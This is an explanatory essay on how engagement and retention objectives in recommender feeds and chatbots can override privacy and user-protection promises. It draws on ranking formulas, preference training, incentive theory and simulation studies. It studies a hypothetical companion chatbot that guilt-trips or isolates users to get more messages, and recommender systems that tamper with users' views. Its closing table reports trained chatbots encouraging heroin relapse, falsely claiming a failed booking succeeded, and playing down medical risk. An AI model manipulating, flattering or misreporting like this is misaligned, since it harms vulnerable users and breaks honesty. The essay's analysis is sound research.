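# When engagement objectives override privacy and user-protection promises in deployed AI products

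## What the systems are told to maximise, and what their makers promise

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots use metrics to guide how they work. A recommender, the system that chooses and orders the items a user sees, ranks posts by what that user will probably do with them. A chatbot's developer trains the model to produce replies that earn better ratings, and may also track how many messages people send and how many of those people return a week later. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, messages sent or time spent. Retention is the share of users who return after a set period. The same companies also make promises about how they will use people's data and protect users from harm. Keeping these promises is often compatible with raising the metrics, since people tend to keep using a product that they find useful and trust. The two conflict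 when raising a metric involves behaviour that the company has publicly promised to avoid.

A companion chatbot is sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to. When a user tells it she is going to bed, it might simply wish her goodnight, and she puts the phone down. It might ask what has been on her mind, and some users will answer. Or it might reply that it hates being left alone, and a few will stay out of something like guilt. A company that has promised to look after its users' well-being should want the plain goodnight. But that reply leads to the fewest messages because it ends the conversation, and a message count doesn't distinguish messages she was glad to write from those she felt obliged to write. Such farewells are ordinary for these products, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is based partly on 1,200 replies to farewells from six of them.

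Engagement can affect that reply during model training, during ranking and serving, and at launch. In training, the developer turns ratings or recorded behaviour into a reward signal, a number that the training procedure pushes the model to increase, and the model can learn a habit of asking one more question. In ranking and serving, software sorts candidate replies while the user waits and puts first whatever it predicts she will react to. At launch, managers run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares the results, and decide which version everybody gets. The distinction matters because different people are responsible for each stage and each stage leaves different evidence. Even if a team trains a model in good faith to behave well, a version that pushes users harder to keep talking can still beat it in the A/B test.

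### How a feed scores a post

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a feed. An engineering post by Facebook (2021) sets out the steps. On average more than 1,000 posts a day are available for each user. Software checks them against the company's integrity measures, and a light model cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimate, for every remaining post, the probability that this particular viewer will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. A weighted sum turns those estimates into one number:

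score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The system ranks posts by score, then breaks up runs of similar items before showing the feed. The weights can differ between viewers, since some people mostly express themselves by liking and others by commenting.

The best-known weights date from Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, presented the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* as a way to favour posts that start conversations between people. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the internal point system behind it from company documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned thirty. The example below uses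 the like and comment weights to score two imaginary posts.

| | Chance of a like × 1 | Chance of a significant comment × 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% gives 0.10 | 0.2% gives 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 4% gives 0.04 | 1% gives 0.30 | 0.34 |

Post B ranks above Post A with less than half the likes. A one-percentage-point increase in comment probability offsets a thirty-point drop in like probability, so B would have tied with A at a comment probability of only 0.4%.

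A CNN Business report, carried by the television station KVIA, described multipliers based on how close the people interacting were, with 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If A's reactions come from friends at full value and B's from fellow group members, B still leads, by 0.17 to 0.16. If B's come from strangers, its score drops to about 0.10 and A wins. The same report defined a significant comment as one with at least five distinct tokens (roughly, words). The threshold doesn't take tone into account, so an insult that meets it counts as much as a kind comment.

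The example is only an illustration, because Hagey and Horwitz described the points as a measure of how well the change was succeeding, and the live ranking formula may have used different weights. For X, formerly Twitter, the ranking weights are public. In March 2023 the company released a large part of its recommendation code, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. If a comment is counted as a reply, B again scores higher than A, at about 0.155 to 0.077. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0 and kept the sum. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a copied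 link now counts forty times as much as a like, and negative reactions carry penalties.

Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Improving the prediction model will more reliably identify the posts that draw comments, but it won't show whether comments deserve thirty points.

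Facebook answered that second question in its 2021 post, saying that it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and which posts are worth their time, and uses the answers to inform the weights. This addresses the charge that such formulas ignore what people want, but the company is still using a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing it wants. The shift from one to the other is easy to miss. On its page about the Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system, Meta, Facebook's parent company, writes of predicting the content people will find "most relevant and valuable", and in the next sentence of selecting what they are "most likely to engage with".

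Because the score is a sum, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that will draw no thoughtful replies can still rise on likes alone. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system as a simulation, fitted it to posts about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 different settings of the weights. They were trying to reduce the extra exposure that posts linking to low-credibility websites gained from quick reactions, but about three quarters of the settings increased it. A rule that held a post back until it passed a threshold of predicted replies and quotes did much better. This is a simulation, and the threshold did not single out posts whose individual claims were misleading, so little can be concluded from it about whether posts are true. But it does suggest why a company cannot always keep a promise by adjusting the weights. If the company promises that something will not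 happen, high scores on other terms can still outweigh the term meant to prevent it.

Outsiders can check only part of how X ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the platform's 2025 code release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not contain. Some weights, such as a factor of 0.75 on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, appeared only as defaults that the live system could override. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. The August 2026 release went further and included the parameters that weigh the signals, as Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks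 the rules, saying it did so to stop bad actors from getting round them. That may well be a good reason, but it means outsiders can read more about how X rewards engagement than about how it protects users.

### How a chatbot learns what people prefer

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing them from a stock of posts, so the objective usually enters earlier. A language model starts out as a predictor of the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant, and a standard way to do so uses human preferences. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score. The fitting works on the difference d between two scores, so that the probability of a person preferring the higher-scoring reply is

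1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If two replies have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by two, the higher-scoring reply has about an 88% chance. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher on average, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but both approaches train it to favour the kinds of replies people chose.

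What the chatbot learns depends on who chooses between its replies and what they can see. A company can write its promises into the guidelines for paid raters, for example by telling them to mark down replies that flatter users or pressure them to stay. This is one way to make a promise part of the objective. However, the raters see a short exchange and seldom learn what happened to the person afterwards.

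Developers can use several kinds of data from the live product. The simplest is a thumbs-up. The developer treats replies that users approved of as the preferred ones, which captures users' judgment at the moment they read the reply, and only from those who click. Conversation length requires no click. Software counts the messages that follow each reply, and the developer rewards replies that are followed by more messages. The plain goodnight gets the lowest possible reward because no messages follow it. Return visits are harder to use as a reward. Whether the woman in the example opens the app on Tuesday depends on her week as well as on Monday's farewell, so the developer has to spread the credit over many replies or train another model to predict her return from the conversation. It is simpler to measure retention in the A/B test.

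This shows which signals to investigate, but not that any particular company trains on them. A developer can use thumbs-up data carefully, and one that never trains on conversation length can still select for it by launching whichever version people talk to longest.

Feeds and chatbots can be compared, with some caution. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a loop common to both, in which a service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents and observes the response. A feed mostly chooses among things other people have made, while a chatbot can rewrite its reply around the user's last objection. Li, Jiang and Liu suggest that this may tighten the loop, but they call it a hypothesis because evidence about feeds does not prove the same effects in chatbots. The technologies are also merging. Bekavac and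 Mayer found Grok involved in X's moderation, annotation and ranking, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on plans to combine language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

### How a company decides what to launch

Training and ranking produce candidate versions, and someone has to decide which to release. An A/B test usually reports many measures at once, and it is important to know which of them can stop a launch. Engineers call such a measure a guardrail metric, and it must not worsen beyond a set limit, however good the other results are. A company that took a promise seriously could make it a guardrail and refuse to release any version that broke it.

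The guardrail can also protect engagement. By 2020 staff at Facebook had found that the ranking system's boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains helped to spread false and divisive material. That spring the company removed the boost for posts about civic affairs and health. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing it more widely. In an internal note quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stands for meaningful social interactions, the point total from the 2018 overhaul. An internal post about a similar expansion at Facebook says the experimenters would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", and growth metrics such as MSI and sessions. So the company did measure harm alongside engagement, but on Stepanov's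 account a fall in engagement could block a safety change, and reading the ranking code would not have revealed that launch rule.

### What companies promise

A stated commitment is a public promise about privacy or user protection, and how binding it is depends a good deal on where the company makes it.

Privacy policies are the most exact of the makers' promises. They set out what data a company collects, why, and who else receives it, so an investigator can compare the policy with the actual flow of data. But they are often also broad, and a policy may permit, deep in its text, a use of data that looks like a betrayal.

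Companies make safety claims to parents through age limits, parental controls, assurances on a website or answers to a legislature. Parents rely on these claims when deciding whether to allow a product, but they do not then see the feed or the conversation, so it is hard for them to notice when a promise has failed.

Published behaviour principles state that a system should be honest and should not flatter users or encourage dependence. OpenAI's principles for advertising also belong in this category. Such documents mix rules with aspirations. A tester can catch an assistant breaking the rule "The assistant will not claim to be human", but cannot test "The assistant supports your well-being", at least until somebody defines what would count as failure.

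A chatbot may also make promises in conversation, such as that a user's secret is safe with it or that it will always be there. No employee approved those words, and the model may have no control over what the company stores or how long the service lasts. But the user hears them from the product, quite possibly while deciding whether to confide something. It seems reasonable to hold the company to such a promise if it designed the character to make it, or knew the character was making it and did nothing. The case is weaker if a model that usually answers correctly makes such a promise once.

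### A test for an override

An override is a breach of a stated commitment that happens, or that a company keeps, because it improves engagement, retention or sales. To call something an override is to make four claims:

1. A stated commitment existed at the time.
2. The product broke it.
3. The breach raised the measure.
4. That gain is why the company adopted the behaviour, or why it kept it.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A dated copy of the promise supports the first, and an audit or a record of where the data went supports the second. The third needs an experiment, because users who write more may get more bad replies just by getting more replies. The fourth is about reasons, so it generally requires internal messages, testimony or a company's own account of what it did.

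The same facts can have several innocent explanations. The breach may be an error, such as a setting that somebody failed to switch off. The company may not have known of the harm. It may have disclosed the trade-off, so that users accepted what now looks like a breach. Or the promise may have been too vague to break. If the promise was vague, or the company disclosed the trade-off plainly where users could find it, the accusation fails at the first two claims. Error and ignorance are relevant to the fourth claim.

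A company's claim of ignorance needs the most careful judgement, because training can produce a profitable breach that nobody looked for. Li, Jiang and Liu make the general point that engagement objectives can shape how people use a system without anyone intending harm. The gain then explains the behaviour, but nobody weighed it against the promise. It is reasonable to ask when the company found out. Until then, the breach is a side effect, though perhaps a negligent one. If the company then leaves the behaviour in place because it improves the metrics, it has chosen those metrics over the promise and can no longer claim that the breach is an error.

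Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot has published a rule that its characters never discourage anyone from leaving, and an audit finds them pleading with people who say goodnight. That covers the first two claims. An A/B test in which the pleading version draws more messages would cover the third. The fourth would still be open, because the characters may plead only because the fiction in their training data has many tearful farewells. A message in which a manager rejects a fix because it would lower message counts would nearly settle it.

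The evidence on Facebook's 2018 ranking change is unusually full for the third and fourth claims, but weaker on whether the company broke a promise. Hagey and Horwitz report that worry about falling engagement was a less publicised motive for the change, that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users in tests that August, and that Zuckerberg later put meaningful social interactions (MSI) ahead of a wider fix. He had announced an aim, to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, and had told users that he expected the time they spent on Facebook to go down, which it did. Staff warned that the platform was getting angrier, and many users in surveys thought their feeds had got worse, but one internal memo also found that people valued the posts they now saw from close connections. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, answered that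 people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. The documents show fairly clearly that engagement could decide whether a safety fix went ahead, but it is hard to name a definite commitment that the ranking change broke, so it remains unproven as an override.

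## Theory: why an optimised measure works against an unmeasured promise

Internal documents can show that engagement decided one launch at one company. Economists and computer scientists have given several answers to the more general question of when to expect a system that maximises one measure to damage something the measure leaves out. These answers rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and doubt another. The models describe things that people value but nobody measures. They do not include promises, but a promise about privacy or well-being usually concerns such a thing.

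Suppose again that the companion chatbot's maker has promised that characters never discourage anyone from leaving. The table below gives invented figures for the chatbot's three replies to "goodnight". The last column gives the chance that a careful reader of the whole exchange would say it broke the promise.

| Reply | Further messages, on average | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodnight | 0.2 | 0 |
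| Question about what is on her mind | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Plea not to be left alone | 2.5 | 0.8 |

If the system is rewarded only for messages, it learns to plead. Changing the numbers in the last column would not alter this, because the reward calculation does not include them.

### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

The oldest of the arguments is about employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even where the employer has a good measure of output, because most jobs contain several tasks and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Their example was teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

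In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at a personal cost C, and the employer receives a benefit B. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best rate of bonus for the first task is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator matters most here because when the two tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should subtract from the bonus the value of the unmeasured work that it drives out. The right bonus can therefore be zero even for something the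 employer wants and can measure perfectly. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

In one special case, the best contract contains no bonus at all. Suppose a contractor is remodelling a house, and the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Assume the job is worthless without some of this care, each hour spent on care is an hour lost to punctuality, and the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and does not mind how the owner divides them. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless.

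The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. A contractor who takes pride in the details will not abandon them for a small bonus, and where the two kinds of effort are poor substitutes, a small bonus does only a little damage. But whenever the tasks compete, there is still some incentive to favour the measured one. A growth team at the chatbot company, for example, might have a target for messages, no measure of how users feel after saying goodnight, and a week of engineering time. It could test warmer pleas or find out which farewells leave people feeling guilty, but only the first would help it meet the target.

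Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, extended the comparison from employees to machines. A reward function resembles a contract that fails to cover every case, and they argue that designers misspecify it unintentionally and unavoidably. An employee may fill some of the gaps out of decency or a sense of what the employer would have wanted. A chatbot may have learned similar habits in earlier training, but rewarding it for messages does nothing to preserve them.

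In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer also has remedies other than a better bonus. It can restrict what workers do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect where performance is hard to measure. It can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. For the chatbot company, that would mean making people with no message target responsible for keeping the promise, though they would need the authority to stop a launch.

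### Maximising an incomplete proxy

Optimising an incomplete measure a little may be harmless or even helpful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens if the optimisation continues. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources rule out unlimited amounts of all of them. A machine receives a proxy that measures only some of these attributes and improves that proxy step by step.

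Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality will push each to about 7.1 and leave the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first and falls later. Someone who looked only at the early results would conclude that the proxy was working, because total value would in fact be rising.

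Under the first theorem, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum if this process converges. If one were higher, the machine could trade some of it for more of what the proxy rewards. The minimum may still be tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which maximising a fixed proxy eventually brings total value below any chosen level, however low. The proxy must increase with each attribute it includes and omit at least one, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of value, the set of states of the world that are both possible and at least that good must also be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to produce this result, because the machine keeps increasing the attributes in the proxy even as each further increase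 adds less and less value.

A user's evening fits the first condition fairly well. It has a fixed number of minutes, and while she may welcome one more exchange, she probably won't welcome the fiftieth at two in the morning. The second condition fits less well, because she can close the app. That limits how badly a single evening can go, so the theorem's unlimited loss does not follow. The first theorem still applies, and it predicts that the system will make her as badly off as her ability to leave allows.

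These theorems also assume that the proxy never changes, whereas companies often revise their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can work. The designer puts the attributes that people currently care about most into the proxy, lets the machine make small changes, and then chooses again. Their guarantee holds only if the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. A company that reviews its metrics once a year but retrains its chatbot every week would have trouble meeting the second condition. Another remedy is to keep every attribute left out of the proxy at its starting level, which is close to what a promise requires, but somebody has to know what those attributes are. Some researchers would instead limit how hard the system optimises, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several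 earlier papers.

A proxy reward can lead to the wrong behaviour even if it includes the outcome people want. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal by passing through a slightly unpleasant intermediate state. Reaching the goal gives a large reward once, then commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state with no reward. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there and never reaching the goal. The example uses extreme values to get this result, but a conversation with a companion chatbot is arguably a similar intermediate step. A user who talks in order to feel better may stop once she does. A system rewarded a little for each message, as well as for helping her, may therefore get the most reward by keeping her talking and never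 fully helping her.

### Pricing a breach and forbidding it

The obvious repair is to put the promise into the reward:

reward = messages − λ × chance of a breach

Here λ is the price of a breach, in messages. The table shows what each reply earns at different prices.

| λ | Plain goodnight | Question | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
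| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

The plea scores highest when λ is below 2, the question scores highest from there up to about 4.33, and the plain goodnight scores highest above that. A company that sets λ at 3 gives up engagement for the sake of its promise and gets rid of the plea, but its chatbot still breaks the promise in three farewells out of ten.

This assumes that the company detects every breach. If its detector catches only half of them, the question appears to breach the promise 15% of the time and the plea 40%. Both thresholds double, to 4 and about 8.67, so a penalty of 5 now selects the question. A company that knew its detector missed half of all breaches could correct for this by doubling the penalty. But detectors seldom miss breaches at random. Suppose this one flags open pleading but never flags a wistful "oh, already?". The system can then learn to produce wistful messages,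 and no penalty will prevent this, because λ multiplies a measured breach rate of zero.

Under a hard constraint, the company instead sets a limit on the chance of a breach, say 5%, and the system picks the reply that draws the most messages from those within the limit. Only the plain goodnight qualifies. The constraint would still exclude the plea if it drew 10 further messages instead of 2.5. With a penalty, that plea would gain 6, lose 5 and win easily, just as a high score on one term of a feed's formula can outweigh a penalty on another.

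The constraint also needs a working detector. If the limit is 20% and the detector catches half of all breaches, the question can have a true breach rate of 30%, measure 15% and pass. A strict limit also removes the seven questions in ten that broke no promise, some of which the user may have been glad to answer. Constraints in real products raise further design and enforcement problems. Their advantage in theory is that nobody has to guess how much engagement a breach might bring.

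### When longer use means less welfare

The message count may not reflect what users want, even though a company could argue that nobody forces them to type. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

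Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the considered self chooses whether to stay. Each item is worth v to the considered self while its interest lasts, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, interest survives with probability q. A session therefore has two parts, one in which the user still gets something from the content and one in which impulse alone keeps her there. On average,

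length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the considered self never opens the app. The following table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | Average session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 items | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 items | 6 |
| Appeals more to impulse (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 items | 4 |
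| Appeals strongly to impulse (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 items | 1 |
| At the limit (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 items | 0 |
| Beyond the limit (q = 0.8, p above 0.83) | 0 items | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, sessions lengthen from five items to six, but one change made the user better off and the other made her worse off. A company can't tell from session length which of these has happened. Further down the table, engagement keeps rising as welfare falls, until the user quits. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that whenever a platform varies only the appeal to impulse, engagement peaks exactly where the user gets nothing from the product.

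Their model concerns posts and videos, but a plea at bedtime looks like an increase in p, because it makes it harder for the woman to stop without giving her a new reason to value the conversation. The question is more ambiguous, since it may appeal to impulse and also lead to a conversation she values. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when appeal and value rise together, the user's welfare can improve at first and then fall, and it peaks before engagement does.

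The model assumes that people's considered preferences are their real ones, which is open to dispute. People sometimes enjoy an evening they had not planned, and a model that counts each impulsive minute as a loss would leave out that enjoyment. The model also assumes that every item is drawn from the same distribution and that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them. Even if these assumptions are relaxed considerably, a company still needs evidence other than the amount of use, as long as some use is valuable and some is only hard to stop.

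### Rewards for changing the user

The example so far has assumed that the user's preferences are fixed, but a system rewarded over weeks can also gain by changing them. Add a fourth reply, in which the character hints that the woman's friends don't really understand her. It draws only one message tonight, against 2.5 for the plea. But suppose it also makes her lonelier and more reliant on the character, so that every later plea draws 3 messages. Over thirty nights, pleading every time yields 75 messages, while opening with the hint and then pleading yields 1 + 29 × 3 = 88. A system that maximises tonight's messages will therefore plead, while one that maximises the monthly total will start with the hint.

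Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave this a precise form. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a sequence of actions. In a feed, a recommendation can affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, and clicks are the reward. If the system can raise its expected reward by changing users' opinions, it can learn to tamper with them. To decide whether a system has learned this, they compare its behaviour with what the same training would have produced if recommendations left opinions unchanged. Any difference counts as tampering, regardless of intentions, which makes the definition useful for judging a machine.

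They then tried it on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made thirty recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. The simulation included one effect from research on polarisation: users who see material from the opposing side become more attached to their own. For users with a political leaning, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their preferences. It then showed them mostly opposing material, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half recommending sources from their own side, once they had become more partisan. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because doing so would have earned no extra reward.

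A much cruder method, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for good results, yet repeated training still led to it. The simulation had only five users, and the experimenters built the polarising effect into it. It shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists on a real platform.

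*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how much engagement is lost by avoiding the problem in a simulation. A system that maximised immediate engagement scored 5.71 for engagement, and one that maximised long-run engagement scored 7.49. When the same choices were scored by the preferences users had held at the start, the results were 1.99 and −0.08. Users of the long-run system were engaging heavily with things they would initially have found worthless. Carroll and colleagues then rewarded the long-run system for also satisfying users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, and its engagement score fell to 5.28.

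Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unrestrained system. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that had already launched the unrestrained version would surely notice it. They say that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and that real users may behave differently. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less, so training on immediate reactions is only a partial defence. A chatbot company can create long-run pressure without long-run training by launching whichever version has the best retention after a month. This pressure is cruder because managers can choose only among existing versions.

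Changing a user's preferences also makes it unclear whether her earlier or later judgment should count. The woman may say after a month that she is happy with the character and sees less of her friends by choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal framework in which the same event can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by her later ones, or the reverse. It shows that existing ways of training systems on human preferences may systematically reward questionable influence when those preferences can change. Asking users whether they are satisfied is therefore an incomplete check, because the system may have influenced their answers. Trying to keep users' preferences fixed is not a solution either, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

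### Why an A/B test can miss the harm

Even a careful company with a guardrail metric for harm may not catch all this before launch, partly because a test needs enough users to detect a difference reliably. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. Together, these two standards contribute a factor of about 7.85 to the number of users needed.

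Suppose users send 10 messages a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new version raises the average by 3%, or 0.3 messages. The number of users needed in each group is

7.85 × 2 × 20² / 0.3² ≈ 70,000

Now suppose the same version doubles a serious harm, from 1 user in 10,000 to 2. For a rare event the variance is almost equal to the rate, so the number becomes

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

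In a test large enough to confirm the gain in messages, there would be about 7 cases of harm in one group and 14 in the other. The difference would have roughly a one in three chance of being statistically significant. On a service with 50 million users, that doubling would mean 5,000 more people harmed.

Software can count messages automatically, but someone has to read conversations or question users to find harm. Two groups of 235,000 users would contain about 70 cases in total, and a reviewer who read the conversations of a random 1% of users would probably find one or none. If reviewers recognised only half the cases they saw, each group would need about 470,000 people.

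Some harms also take longer to appear than the test lasts. Li and colleagues, writing about harms that build up through repeated use of AI, note that an average can hide a group of users who are doing badly, while a search through many small groups can turn up differences that are due only to chance. A version that is good for most people and very bad for a few could pass a test that compares averages after two weeks.

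Companies should not take too much comfort from this argument, because it applies only to rare consequences. The breach itself may be common, and a plea that breaks the promise in 80% of farewells will show up in a few dozen conversations. The launch rule also matters, and choosing it is not a statistical question. If the rule is to launch unless the test proves harm, a small test favours launching. If the company must first rule out a doubling of harm, the same test holds the version back.

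### How profit might protect the promise

A serious objection to everything above is that companies want profits over years, and a message count is only a rough guide to those. Suppose that each breach has a probability k of driving the woman away for good, and that she would otherwise have sent V more messages. The company's long-run objective is then messages minus kV times the chance of a breach. This is the penalty from before, with λ equal to kV, but now it follows from the profit motive alone. If she would have sent another 500 messages and a breach drives her away 1% of the time, λ is 5 and the plain goodnight is the most profitable reply.

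Companies have other reasons to keep their promises. Users warn their friends, and parents delete apps. A lawsuit can cost far more than one customer's subscription, and a company with a reputation for keeping its word can charge more or spend less on finding new users. The model of impulsive and considered selves partly supports this argument, because a platform that pushes engagement too far loses the user entirely. Users have different limits and no company knows them exactly, so a prudent company would leave some margin. On this view, engagement conflicts with promises mostly because companies measure over short periods, and a company that tracked retention for long enough would end up behaving well.

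The argument works when users notice a breach, connect it with the product and have somewhere better to go, and when the decision-makers will still be there to bear the loss. These conditions are not unusual, and an assistant that gives obviously wrong answers to paying customers probably meets all of them. But the conclusion is sensitive to k. If a breach drives the woman away 0.5% of the time, λ is 2.5 and the company does best by asking the question. At 0.2%, λ is 1 and it does best by pleading. Field experiments on feeds offer some evidence about which rate is more realistic.

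Slow or hidden harms make k small. Li and colleagues point out that a gradual change in a person leaves no single event to inspect, and that someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be using it because they are isolated. Such a user has little reason to blame the product and may never leave it. Privacy breaches can be even harder to notice, because the conversation may not change when the company passes the data on.

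Habit also weakens the argument. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, users are quite sophisticated and leave as soon as they expect a visit to do them more harm than good. Leaving protects them from a net loss, but a platform that maximises engagement can still take away nearly all the benefit before they go. If the product has changed the user's preferences, k may even be negative. The hint about her friends makes the woman less likely to leave, so a company that studies retention will count it as an improvement.

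Lock-in also makes users put up with more breaches, because it makes leaving harder. A user who has confided in one character for a year would have to start again with another, and would lose whatever the first has stored about her. On a social network, she would leave her friends behind.

Competition can help or hurt, depending on what users notice. If they can see which company keeps its promises, a rival that pleads with them will lose customers. If they mostly notice which character they talked to last night, a company that doesn't plead loses their time to its rival and may eventually lose them altogether. Each company might then prefer that none of them plead, but be unwilling to stop alone. Legal liability can change this by penalising all of them for breaches, but the expected penalty is proportional to the chance that somebody discovers a breach and can prove it. A penalty equivalent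 to 10 messages, with a one in ten chance of being imposed, adds only 1 to λ.

A company may also have a long-run interest that its staff do not share. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat customer goodwill as a hard-to-measure asset and show that the right incentives depend on who owns it. In their example of fast-food chains, franchisees who own their restaurants keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profits. Strong incentives are safer for franchisees, who lose money if customers stop coming back. Their reasoning suggests giving employees weak incentives on the measured task. A product manager with a quarterly target for messages instead has a strong incentive like a franchisee's, although the reputation at risk belongs to the company.

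## Experiments that train or instruct models to please, retain or sell

Researchers can test whether a target for the number of messages would lead to a chatbot that pleads with users, even if nobody asked for one. They choose a reward, train a model on it and compare its behaviour before and after. Most of these experiments use a second language model to play the users. This makes them cheap and spares real people the harm, but real people may not react in the same way.

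### Training on a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation where a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

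| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as going back to heroin | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request that fails because the booking tool returns an error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubt about a risky choice, such as skipping medication after a transplant | Play down the risk so that the user goes ahead |
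| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's own view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

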